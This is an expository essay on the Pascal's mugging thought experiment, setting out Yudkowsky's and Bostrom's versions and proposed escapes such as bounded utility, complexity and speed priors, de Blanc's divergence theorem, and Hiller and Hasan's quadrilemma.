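# Pascal's Mugging and the Proposed Ways Out of It

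## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when unsure what will happen. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward in return, or threatens enormous harm if he doesn't get it. He offers no evidence beyond his word, and his target thinks he is almost certainly lying. But there is still a tiny chance that he is telling the truth, and he can name a figure so large that, when multiplied by that chance, it still outweighs the money. The standard theory of rational choice then seems to require the target to pay, which strikes many people as absurd.

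Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, described the problem and gave it its name. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast it as a three-page dialogue. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the argument of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal that one should bet on God's existence because the prize, if God exists, is infinite. (People now also use "Pascal's mugging" loosely, for almost any appeal to a long shot with high stakes.)

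### Credence, evidence and expected utility

Suppose a friend deals one card face down from a shuffled pack and offers a bet that costs a dollar now and pays back twelve dollars if the card is an ace. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so a sensible person puts the chance at 4/52, or 7.7%. That figure is her credence, meaning how probable she takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. It is also her prior, the credence she holds before considering a given piece of evidence.

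Now she draws ten more cards and finds no ace. Forty-two cards remain unseen, including all four aces, so her credence should rise to 4/42, or 9.5%. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, uses these draws (without the bet) to show what it means to update on evidence. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Drawing ten cards without an ace is about 1.26 times as probable if the face-down card is an ace, because the pack then has one fewer ace. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 48 by this ratio gives 4 to 38, which is a probability of 4/42. Evidence with a ratio below 1 would have lowered her credence.

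Whether to take the bet depends on the prize as well as the odds. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adding the results. Under expected utility theory, a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility. If she values every dollar equally, the bet is worth 12 × 4/52 − 1, or about −0.08 dollars, before she sees the ten cards, and 12 × 4/42 − 1, or about +0.14 dollars, afterwards, so she should decline at first and accept later.

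A bigger prize can make up for worse odds. At one chance in a million, the dollar is well spent once the prize passes a million dollars. Whether a big enough prize can make up for any odds, however long, depends on whether utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome's value can exceed some fixed limit. If that limit is a million times the value of the dollar, a one-in-a-billion chance can never justify spending the dollar, whatever the prize. If utility is unbounded, then for any outcome a better one by any margin is possible, so some prize is always big enough. Money is a poor example because a second million does less for most people than the first. The two muggings therefore involve lives and happy days, where it is easier to believe that each one counts as much as the last.

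Unbounded utility is also different from infinite utility. Utilities can have no upper limit even if each one is finite, just as there is no largest whole number although every whole number is finite. Hájek and Jackson note in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that unbounded utility, unlike infinite utility, is consistent with the standard axioms.

### Yudkowsky's threat

In Yudkowsky's version, a man demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name, so the man is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he can use a far larger computer outside it.

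The arrows are a shorthand, due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, for numbers too large to write out. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below it, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3).

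The last of these numbers comes from a sequence that starts with 3, where each new entry is a tower of threes whose height is the previous entry. The second entry is the 7.6 trillion above. The third is 3^^^3, which has too many digits to write out even with all the atoms in the known universe. The number of people under threat is the entry at position 3^^^3.

Yudkowsky's point was that a respectable way of assigning priors does not make the credence in such a wild claim as small as the number is large. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations), uses a complexity prior, in which a hypothesis's starting probability halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The man's story is complicated, since it needs a simulated world, an outside operator and a line of communication between them. Suppose that describing all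 this takes a million bits. Its prior is then 2 to the power of minus one million, a decimal point followed by about 301,000 zeros. But a tower of just four threes has some 3.6 trillion digits, which is more than enough to outweigh that prior. And since a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, raising the threat from a thousand people to 3^^^^3 adds hardly anything to the length of the description, so the stakes can grow much faster than the complexity.

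The post was partly about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that a person would laugh the man off, but an AI that really calculated this way would have no such reflex, and the remote chance of 3^^^^3 deaths would override everything else in its calculations. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not state the rule he would be following if he refused, and he left the problem open.

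### Bostrom's offer

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will bring him double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger offers ten times the contents. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal has a good answer, which is that he finds the promise less credible as it gets larger. His wallet holds 10 livres, and a man in an alley is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

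The mugger then offers Pascal utility instead of money. He first gets Pascal to confirm that he maximizes expected utility, that he measures utility in happy days of life, that his utility is unbounded (2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000), and that he is not averse to risk and does not value later days less. The mugger then says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion (10^−15), and his credence that the mugger both has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16).

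The rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, since 10^−16 × 10^16 = 1. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 utils, for a price of 1.

The deal's expected surplus for Pascal is 99 utils. The promised days come to about 2.7 quadrillion years, roughly 200,000 times the present age of the universe. He would lose his wallet in all but one of every 10 quadrillion such deals. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

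Pascal's second answer was to a question about *any* promise, so it sets a minimum for his credence however much the mugger offers. His sensible remark about the 20,000 livres therefore no longer helps him.

The mugger also insists that his word must be at least weak evidence for his story. Hiller and Hasan (2023) doubt this in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. A being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet, so the mugger is more likely to ask for one if he has no powers than if he has them. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and Pascal should believe the story less after hearing it than before. That seems right to me, but Pascal's lower credence is still positive, and the mugger can offset the drop by promising more.

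### Why the finite prize matters

In a last attempt at escape, Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". Much of the literature on the original Wager therefore doesn't apply, because it deals with problems caused by infinite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility, so tossing a coin over whether to bet on God is exactly as good as betting on God outright, and rival gods who offer infinite rewards tie for first place. Infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom of the standard theory, which implies that a great prize is worth no more than a modest sure thing if the chance of winning it is small enough.

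With a finite prize, continuity holds, and half the chance of winning is worth half as much. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected surplus of 99 utils, while tossing a coin to decide whether to hand it over has one of 49.5. Rival muggers are still possible, but, as Yudkowsky observed, finite stakes do not automatically cancel, and any small imbalance between the probabilities is enough to settle the choice.

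### How the two versions differ

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's makes an offer. The arithmetic is the same either way, and Yudkowsky himself retold the story in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) as an offer to save 3^^^^3 people from dying. The difference matters more for arguments about exploitation, because it is profitable to threaten someone who is known to give in, whereas an honest offer leaves the person who accepts it better off.

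The threat and the offer also affect different people. The threat is to kill 3^^^^3 strangers, while the offer gives all the promised days of life to Pascal. The mugger adds a benefit to some orphans of the Seventh Dimension, but the calculation works without them. The argument that one person is wildly unlikely to control the fate of so many others therefore applies strongly to the threat but much less to the offer. A ceiling on value, however, may be easier to accept for a single life than for a population of separate people.

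The two cases also differ in the order of events. The target of the threat hears the number first and can let it affect how far he believes the man, whereas Pascal commits himself to a credence before the mugger chooses the number. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the dialogue, Pascal complains that this is like a contest to name the higher number, which whoever goes second can always win, and he declines to quote odds before he has heard the reward. The complaint is fair, but I doubt that it settles much by itself. Once the mugger has offered 10^18 days, Pascal still needs some credence that they will arrive. To refuse on expected utility grounds, he needs a reason to put that credence below 10^−18, a hundred times lower than the figure he gave.

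Bostrom's offer is the more useful of the two for testing a proposed solution, because anyone can calculate its expected value from the definite numbers given for the price, the credence and the prize.

### The premises

Three assumptions carry Pascal from the mugger's promise to the loss of his wallet:

1. Value has no upper limit, so that a large enough finite promise is worth more than any given amount.
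2. Pascal has a positive credence that paying will get him what the mugger promises, and this credence does not shrink fast enough to offset the growth of the promise.
3. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Let *N* be the number of days promised, *V(N)* their value in utils, *p(N)* the credence that paying will bring them, and *c* the price. Ignoring all other consequences, Pascal should pay when *p(N)* × *V(N)* > *c*. In the dialogue, *V(N)* is just *N* and *p(N)* stays at 10^−16, so any promise of more than 10^16 days is enough. The mugger can still win if the credence falls as *N* grows. If it fell in proportion to 1/√*N*, for example, the product would still grow without limit. If it fell in proportion to 1/*N*, the product would stay constant, and if that constant were no greater than *c*, no promise would be enough.

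Most proposed ways out involve rejecting one of these assumptions. One is to replace unlimited value with bounded utility, so that past some point, further happy days add almost nothing.

Several other proposals challenge the credence. Perhaps larger promises deserve proportionally less belief, or perhaps a hypothesis deserves a lower prior the more people one could affect if it were true (a leverage penalty). Or perhaps people estimate tiny probabilities so unreliably that we should not take a figure like 10^−16, produced on the spot, at face value in a calculation.

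A third group of proposals replaces expected utility maximization with other decision rules. Probability discounting treats chances below some threshold as zero. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility transforms the probability of doing better before multiplying it by the gain. A quantile rule ranks options by the outcome at a fixed point in each option's distribution, such as the median.

Some replies accept all three assumptions but add a consideration missing from the mugger's calculation. Refusing might be about as likely as paying to bring vast rewards. Paying might also show others that Pascal pays muggers, and so attract more of them.

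One can also accept the whole argument and hand over the wallet. This response fits a general view that philosophers call fanaticism. As Hájek and Jackson state it, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a second finite good so large that having it with that probability is better than having the first for sure. The view has serious defenders, mainly because the alternatives also have odd consequences. But the premises may lead to a conclusion that even a fanatic would not want, since on some ways of filling them in, the expected utility of every action, including paying and refusing, has no definite value.

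## Does the problem need a mugger at all?

Yudkowsky meant the mugger only as an illustration, and in *Pascal's Muggle* he regretted not making this clear in his first post. He thought the problem came from combining the standard way of assigning probabilities with the standard way of choosing, and that it would exist even if nobody ever made anyone an offer. A commenter on the original post had already noticed that you can mug yourself, just by wondering whether the fate of 3^^^^3 people might depend on what you do next. If every possibility gets some probability, so does this one, and so do others involving still larger numbers. Yudkowsky worried that a remote chance of affecting 3^^4 people would dominate all our decisions, that an even remoter chance of affecting 3^^5 people would dominate that, and so on without end.

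Whether this happens depends on whether the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so it matters exactly how a complexity prior assigns probabilities.

### From program length to probability

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. The length of an English description is a poor guide to complexity. Thor is easier to describe in words than the equations of electromagnetism, but as Yudkowsky points out, a program that simulates Thor has to simulate a complete mind, which takes far more code than simulating the equations.

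Now suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular program of 20 bits is 2^−20, or one in 1,048,576. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x* is the chance that a program written this way prints something that begins with *x*. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula:

*M(x)* = the sum of 2^−ℓ(*p*) over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*,

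where ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. The shortest program contributes the largest term, so *M(x)* is roughly 2 to the power of minus the Kolmogorov complexity. To predict the next bit, one divides the prior of the longer string by the prior of the string seen so far.

If the string stands for everything a person will ever observe, each program that prints it is a hypothesis about the world. A hypothesis whose program is 20 bits long needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds.

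This prior depends on the choice of universal machine (a computer that can run any program), which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies as the definition's only free parameter. But one universal machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the priors by no more than a fixed factor, and the mugger can offset that factor by naming a larger number. No algorithm can calculate the prior exactly, because none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, although *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes algorithms that approximate the prior. This doesn't stop the mugger either, because the argument below needs only a lower limit on the probabilities.

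### Why short descriptions of huge numbers matter

In ordinary binary, *n* bits can specify a number up to about 2^*n*. Including those bits in a program makes its prior about 2^*n* times smaller, so the size of the number and the penalty roughly balance. But the program can also use the *n* bits as an exponent and compute a number up to about 2^(2^*n*). With ten bits, the penalty is a factor of about a thousand, while the number can be around 2^1000, which has more than 300 digits. This is why Yudkowsky wrote that it takes at least two exponentiations for the number to grow faster than the penalty.

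He illustrated the point with two promises. In the first, the mugger offers to save 10^100 lives. A person might reply that the full story takes more than 332 bits to specify. Since 2^−332 is about 10^−100, the complexity prior would then be small enough to cancel the promise. At exactly 332 bits, the offer is worth 1.14 lives in expectation, which would easily justify paying five dollars. At 342 bits, it is worth about a thousandth of a life. The reply therefore works if the story is comfortably longer than 332 bits, which it probably is.

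The second promise is of 10^(10^100) lives, a googolplex. For the prior to cancel that number, the story would have to take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, more than 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the mugger has only applied exponentiation once more, which makes the story only slightly more complicated. Suppose the first story took 400 bits and the change adds 20. The prior falls by a factor of about a million, to around 10^−126, and the expected number of lives saved is 10^(10^100 − 126). Subtracting 126 from an exponent that large makes no practical difference.

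By this standard, Bostrom's mugger offers too few happy days. Yudkowsky complained that 10^18 is too small to show the fault, because he would willingly put the chance that a random person is a "Matrix Lord" below one in 10^18. Any story longer than 60 bits has a complexity prior below that, and describing a magical Operator of the Seventh Dimension surely takes more than 60 bits. The complexity prior therefore gives Pascal a principled reason for a lower credence than the 10^−16 he volunteered. He still isn't safe, because the mugger can name a googolplex of days instead. Yudkowsky also held that ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms, involve numbers too small to cause this problem.

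### De Blanc's theorem

A single enormous term is already a problem, but an expected utility is a sum over all the possibilities, and that sum may have no value. Suppose the possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If their utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the running total approaches 2, so the sum converges even though the utilities have no upper limit. If the utilities are 3, 9, 27 and so on, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

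The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the second kind of behaviour is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions:

1. The environment is a function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (what the agent perceives). The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far.
2. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits those results. If one numbers all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, some computable function gives a positive lower limit for the probability of each such hypothesis from its program's number.
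3. Utility depends only on the number the agent perceives. It is unbounded, and its absolute size never falls below that of some unbounded computable function.

Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies the last condition. A complexity prior satisfies the second, because a program's length sets a minimum probability for the hypothesis it describes.

The expected utility of an input *k* that the agent has not tried is the sum, over every hypothesis *f*, of *p(f)* × *U(f(k))*. To show that this sum does not converge, de Blanc defined a function *B(x)* as the largest output of any program numbered from 0 to *x* that finishes when run on *k*. *B* resembles the Busy Beaver numbers that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, which measure how much a program of a given size can produce before it stops.

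No computable function stays above *B* from some point onwards. If one did, adding a large enough constant would give a computable function *F* that is above *B* everywhere. By the recursion theorem, a result of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can be written to use its own number, so some program, number *q* say, outputs *F(q)* whatever its input. But *B(q)* is the largest output of any program up to number *q*, so it must be at least *F(q)*, which contradicts the assumption that *F* is always larger. Hence *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

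The rest of the proof turns these programs into muggings. For each *x*, it converts the program that produces *B(x)* into a hypothesis about the environment. Under that hypothesis, every input tried so far gives the result the agent actually saw, and every new input gives a result whose utility has an absolute value of at least *B(x)*. The conversion is mechanical, so the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/*r(x)*, where *r* is a computable function. Because *r* is computable, *B(x)* exceeds *r(x)* for infinitely many *x*. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely many terms with an absolute value of at least 1, so it cannot converge.

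A bounded utility function always has convergent expected utilities. De Blanc showed that, under his assumptions about the prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

A prior that works well for prediction can fail badly for choice. Yudkowsky's explanation is that no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so hypotheses have less influence on a prediction as they become more complex. Utilities have no such upper limit, so a hypothesis with almost no weight can still contribute an enormous amount to expected utility.

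### What this does to Pascal's choice

The mugger's figure of 99 utils counts only the possibility that he has magical powers and will use them as promised. A full calculation would include every other possibility. If Pascal uses a complexity prior, values happy days without limit, and has a utility function that depends only on what he perceives, the theorem applies to both of his options, so neither handing over the wallet nor keeping it has a finite expected utility.

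De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. It also considers good and bad possibilities separately. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can detect, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below, expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

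Pascal has no expected-utility reason to pay in any of these cases, because neither paying nor refusing has a higher expected utility. At best, the two tie at infinity. The theorem therefore supports a different objection from the one in Bostrom's dialogue, where the theory had the unwelcome implication that Pascal should pay. The problem here is that he can't use the theory to choose between options at all, even in everyday decisions that don't involve the mugger.

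Subtracting the value of refusing from the value of paying under each hypothesis, and then adding up the differences, does not rescue the comparison either. One can easily alter De Blanc's construction so that the environment gives a vast reward for paying and something ordinary for refusing, which makes infinitely many of the differences at least 1.

Adding the possibilities in some special order does not help either. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the probabilities are 2^−*n* and the utilities are (−2)^*n*/*n*. The terms are then −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to about −0.69 in that order. Taking four positive terms after each negative one gives exactly 0, although the possibilities are the same. If an agent relied on such totals, its choices would depend on the order in which it listed the possibilities.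 De Blanc's sums have no finite total in any order, because they contain infinitely many terms of size 1 or more.

### How much rests on the assumptions?

De Blanc thought the assumption about perception was perhaps his most questionable. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about his perception of his family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The assumption suits Bostrom's Pascal reasonably well, since Pascal wants happy days and would notice having them, but it does not suit Yudkowsky's threat, because the target will never perceive the 3^^^^3 people who die if he keeps his five dollars. De Blanc claimed no result for utilities that depend on things the agent never perceives, though he thought his argument might extend to some of them.

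An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, tries to extend it. The note considers the possibility that the universe is a program that reproduces everything you have observed, computes a number *f(m)*, and then simulates one long, happy life *f(m)* times. The program's length is a fixed *C* bits plus about log *m* bits to specify *m*, so its prior is about 2^−*C*/*m*. If every life counts equally, expected utility includes a constant times the sum of *f(m)*/*m*, which diverges if *f(m)* is *m*^^^*m*, or even just *m*². The note assumes that identical lives add up, which some people deny, and that lives simulated inside such a program count as real. But a program could vary the lives, which would avoid the first assumption, and anyone who takes Yudkowsky's threat seriously has already accepted something close to the second.

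The theorem also does not apply to utility functions that no program can compute. De Blanc gives the example of someone whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything he perceives. This utility is unbounded, yet every policy has a finite expected utility, because only long programs can produce complex experiences and long programs are improbable. It is hard to see why anyone would value complexity in this way. The theorem does apply to a more familiar kind of diminishing returns, in which utility is the logarithm of the number of happy days, because that function is still unbounded and computable. The same is true of the logarithm of the logarithm.

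The 2007 proof also relies on a less visible assumption, that a single perception can be any whole number. This allows infinitely many distinguishable experiences at one moment, which no human sense organ can provide. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which predicts with a version of the Solomonoff prior and maximizes its total reward. The agent has finitely many possible perceptions at each step but may go on forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one for which events far enough in the future make as little difference as you like.

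This is consistent with de Blanc's result, because every continuous utility function is bounded when there are finitely many possible perceptions at each step. If one were unbounded, you could choose perceptions one after another so that arbitrarily large values always remained possible, and the function could not be continuous at the resulting infinite history. Pascal's utility function falls outside this class, because he told the mugger that he does not value later days any less. If he discounted them steeply enough, his lifetime total would be bounded.

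The remaining option is to change the prior. De Blanc suggests that perhaps not every computable environment deserves consideration. But an agent that gives an environment a probability of zero can never come to believe in it, whatever it sees. A milder remedy is to keep every hypothesis and make the extreme ones much less probable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* observed that unbounded utility is harmless so long as extremely good and bad events are improbable enough. The commenter's example was the sum of 1/2, 2/4, 3/8 and so on, which converges. An expected utility that converges in this way will still converge after new evidence, provided that the sum also converges when every utility is replaced by its absolute value, because learning something that had probability *P* can multiply that sum by at most 1/*P*.

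The prior must then fall faster than any computable function of program length. A leverage penalty could do this because it depends on how many people a hypothesis lets one affect. A penalty on the amount of computation required could also do this in some cases.

### Charging for time and memory

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program runs and how much memory it uses, so a short program that simulates 3^^^^3 people can still have a relatively high probability. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which *The New AI* describes, also takes running time into account. Under it, the combined probability of all outputs that cannot be computed within time *t* is at most proportional to 1/*t*. If simulating each person takes at least one step, the probability of a threat to simulate *N* people falls at least as fast as 1/*N*, so raising *N* no longer raises the expected loss without limit.

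Speed priors are useful tools for prediction. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant that an algorithm can compute, though very slowly. It proves that the variant can learn to predict any sequence whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length).

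However, penalizing programs for running time answers the mugger only if value takes time to produce. A program needs only about *n* steps to print a 1 followed by *n* zeros, so anyone who valued the number on a bank statement for its own sake would still face sums that diverge. Penalizing memory use is weaker still, because a program can simulate people one after another in the same memory, with a counter to track how many it has simulated.

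The charge also does little against Bostrom's offer. Suppose the hypothesis includes the ordinary universe, with 10^80 atoms and a history of some 5 × 10^12 days, and the work is proportional to atoms multiplied by days. The universe then takes about 5 × 10^92 units of work. Pascal's body has about 10^28 atoms, so 10^18 extra days for him take about 10^46 units, far too little to affect the total. The charge begins to matter only when the promise takes a large amount of work compared with the universe already in the hypothesis.

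In his first post, Yudkowsky considered penalizing explanations for the time and memory they require. He called this "a hack that solves the problem", but he doubted that it was true. If explanations were less likely because they took more computation, we should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than real galaxies. Each of us should also suspect that the world is a rough simulation of his own mind, which would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. More observations would not tell us which explanation is right, because a good enough backdrop looks the same as the real thing.

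A defender could reply that the backdrop needs extra code to decide what to show, which counts against it. If real galaxies took 10^20 times as many steps to compute as painted ones, 66 bits of extra code would cancel the backdrop's advantage. The reply is much weaker for quantum physics. If the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of particles, a universe of 10^80 particles could face a penalty of something like 10^80 bits, and no plausible amount of extra code in a world that takes fewer steps would offset that.

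Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) added an argument from the history of science. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, and a rule that counted each additional star or galaxy against a theory would have been wrong every time. He also described a choice that such a rule would distort. Suppose we could send a ship to found a colony so far away that the expansion of the universe would prevent any message from coming back. A prior that penalizes computation gives us some reason to think that the ship will vanish once it is out of reach, because a universe that stops simulating the colonists requires less computation. We would then have less reason to send them, even if we had no doubts about the ship.

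## Should a larger promise be believed less?

When the mugger offered 20,000 livres, Pascal's first reaction was to believe him less. If Pascal's credence had kept falling as the promises grew, the mugger might never have found a number large enough to persuade him. This way out doesn't require limiting value, changing expected utility theory, or assuming anything about how much computation the universe takes. Pascal only has to show that his credence should fall quickly enough to offset the larger promises.

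Let *p(x)* be his credence that he will receive *x* utils if the mugger promises *x* utils and he pays. The offer is never worth a price of *c* utils when

*x* × *p(x)* < *c* for every *x*.

The credence must always stay below *c*/*x*. If the wallet is worth 1 util, Pascal's credence in a promise of 10^30 days must be below 10^−30.

### Baumann's number game

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a short reply to Bostrom in the same journal, compares the mugging to a series of games. In the Very Simple Game, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody wants to go first. In Still The Very Simple Game, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same as *m* being greater than *n*, so the multiplication changes nothing. In Looks Like A Tricky Game, the owner of some possession chooses between keeping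 it and handing it over for a probability *p* of getting something with utility *m*. If the owner has to state *p* before the other player chooses *m*, he is again going first. Pascal's *n* was 10 quadrillion, and the mugger answered with an *m* of 1,000 quadrillion.

Baumann advises hearing the promise before stating a credence, because the chance that the mugger will deliver depends on what he has promised. In a footnote, Baumann observes that Pascal reasoned this way about the 20,000 livres and that the mugger did not object. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, agrees with the advice but criticizes Baumann for calling a credence independent of the promise "extremely implausible" without really explaining why.

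The complaint matters because the games explain only why it is unwise to speak first. If Pascal really thinks there is at least a 10^−16 chance that the mugger will keep his word, whatever the promise, then multiplying in private will still lead him to conclude that he should pay.

### Can Pascal doubt "any promise"?

The mugger can argue that there is a limit to how much Pascal may doubt a larger promise. His argument rests on an unlimited claim, that he can deliver any finite number of happy days and will deliver however many he promises. If this claim is true, he will keep a promise of 10 days, of 10^18 days or of a googolplex. So whatever number the mugger names, Pascal's credence that the days will arrive can't be lower than his credence, at that moment, in the unlimited claim. A LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, uses this point against Baumann. It argues that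 the mugger would produce a large reward by the same magic as a small one, so Pascal should ask whether the man has magic, and the size of the reward is irrelevant.

A commenter on the post gave the example of a mugger who promises to do an easy card trick. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10^30 chance that he has magical powers and will keep any promise. You should still be about 80% sure that he will do the trick, so clearly his promise ought to change your credence. But he can do a card trick without magic. The example therefore shows that a promise can be much more credible than the unlimited claim, while Pascal needs a promise that is less credible than that claim.

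*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* goes further and argues that nobody can have a credence about "any promise" at all. It reasons that the mugger might name any of infinitely many numbers, and that if each had a positive probability of payment, the total would have to be 1 or infinity, neither of which makes sense. This wrongly treats the probabilities as shares of a single total. You can be 99% sure that a friend would repay a ten-dollar loan and also 99% sure that she would repay a twenty-dollar loan. In the same way, you can consistently give every promise a credence of at least 10^−16.

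In Hiller and Hasan's version of the dialogue, the mugger concedes that Pascal may lower his credence once he hears the number promised. If Pascal's credence in the unlimited claim drops far enough each time the number goes up, no promise will be worth handing over his wallet for. Otherwise, to keep his wallet, he has to give the unlimited claim a credence of zero from the start.

### Hiller and Hasan's quadrilemma

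Hiller and Hasan let Pascal try out some actual figures. He won't state a credence for "any promise", but he agrees to state one for each number of days *x*:

*p(x)* = 1/(10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)).

*p(x)* is about one in a billion for a single day and about 10^−24 for 10^18 days, so Bostrom's offer is now worth about a millionth of a util. No promise is worth more than a millionth, because *x* × *p(x)* is a millionth of *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which is always less than 1. The function therefore satisfies the condition for any price of a millionth of a util or more.

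The mugger points out that Pascal doesn't yet know which promise he will hear. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of *n* days is 1/2^*n*, which makes the value of paying before he hears it

the sum of *n*/(2^*n* × 10^6 × (*n* + 1,000)) over *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

This is about 2 × 10^−9, though Hiller and Hasan put it at about 1 × 10^−9. The sum of *n*/2^*n* is 2, nearly all of it comes from small values of *n*, and for those the rest of the denominator is close to a billion. Pascal still keeps his wallet under the corrected figure.

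The mugger's boss then walks into the alley and explains, through the mugger, that whenever he would promise *x* days, 2^*x* colleagues silently promise *x* days each. Pascal has no reason to trust them any less than the mugger. This multiplies every term of the sum by 2^*n*, which cancels the 2^*n* in the denominator and leaves *n*/(10^6 × (*n* + 1,000)). These terms approach a millionth instead of zero, so the total grows without limit, with the first million or so terms adding up to 1 util. Pascal gives her story a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing an infinite total by 10^18 leaves it infinite.

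Pascal recognizes the trick from the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails and the prize is 2^*n* rubles for *n* heads. Each possible number of heads adds half a ruble to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging the deeper problem. The casino has to provide a coin and show that it has some money, while the mugger has to provide nothing. Anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is silently making such an offer.

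Pascal's next move is to change his function to 1/(10^6 × (2^*x* + 1,000)). He also raises his credence in the colleagues to one in 10 quadrillion. The sum now converges, to about 5 × 10^−24 on these figures, although Hiller and Hasan give 10^−25. The mugger replies that this is ad hoc. Pascal was content with his first function until it gave an answer he didn't like, and he admits that he has no idea what the function should look like apart from wanting the total to stay finite. He sums up his position as a choice between four bad options:

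1. He can state a credence with a minimum above zero, and the mugger will promise enough to overcome it.
2. He can let his credence fall at the same rate as the promise grows, and face something like the St. Petersburg game.
3. He can let it fall exponentially faster, and be ad hoc if he keeps changing the function to meet each new offer.
4. He can refuse to state any credences, but he has no independent reason to refuse here, and he may then wonder whether he can state them about anything.

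The third option is worse than Hiller and Hasan suggest, because Pascal's new function fails even against the offer it was designed for. Once the mugger has named *x*, the 2^*x* colleagues are offering *x* days each, and multiplying the total by the new credence gives about *x*/10^6 utils. Pascal's doubts about the colleagues reduce this to *x*/10^22. A promise of 10^24 days is therefore worth 100 utils, the same as Bostrom's original offer. The sum converged only because Pascal thought the mugger was extremely unlikely to make such a large promise, which doesn't help once the mugger has made it.

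The second option is better than it looks. Pascal's first function went wrong because he applied it to what one man was promising, when the whole group was promising *x* × 2^*x* days. As that total grew, his credence fell only about as fast as the reciprocal of the total's logarithm. The mugger didn't need an infinite sum to exploit this. Even with Pascal's credence about the colleagues at one in 10^18, a promise of 84 days from each of them is worth about 1.5 utils. If Pascal instead applies the same function to the total, and the colleagues will either all keep their promises or all break them, the offer is worth less than a millionth of a util, however many colleagues there are.

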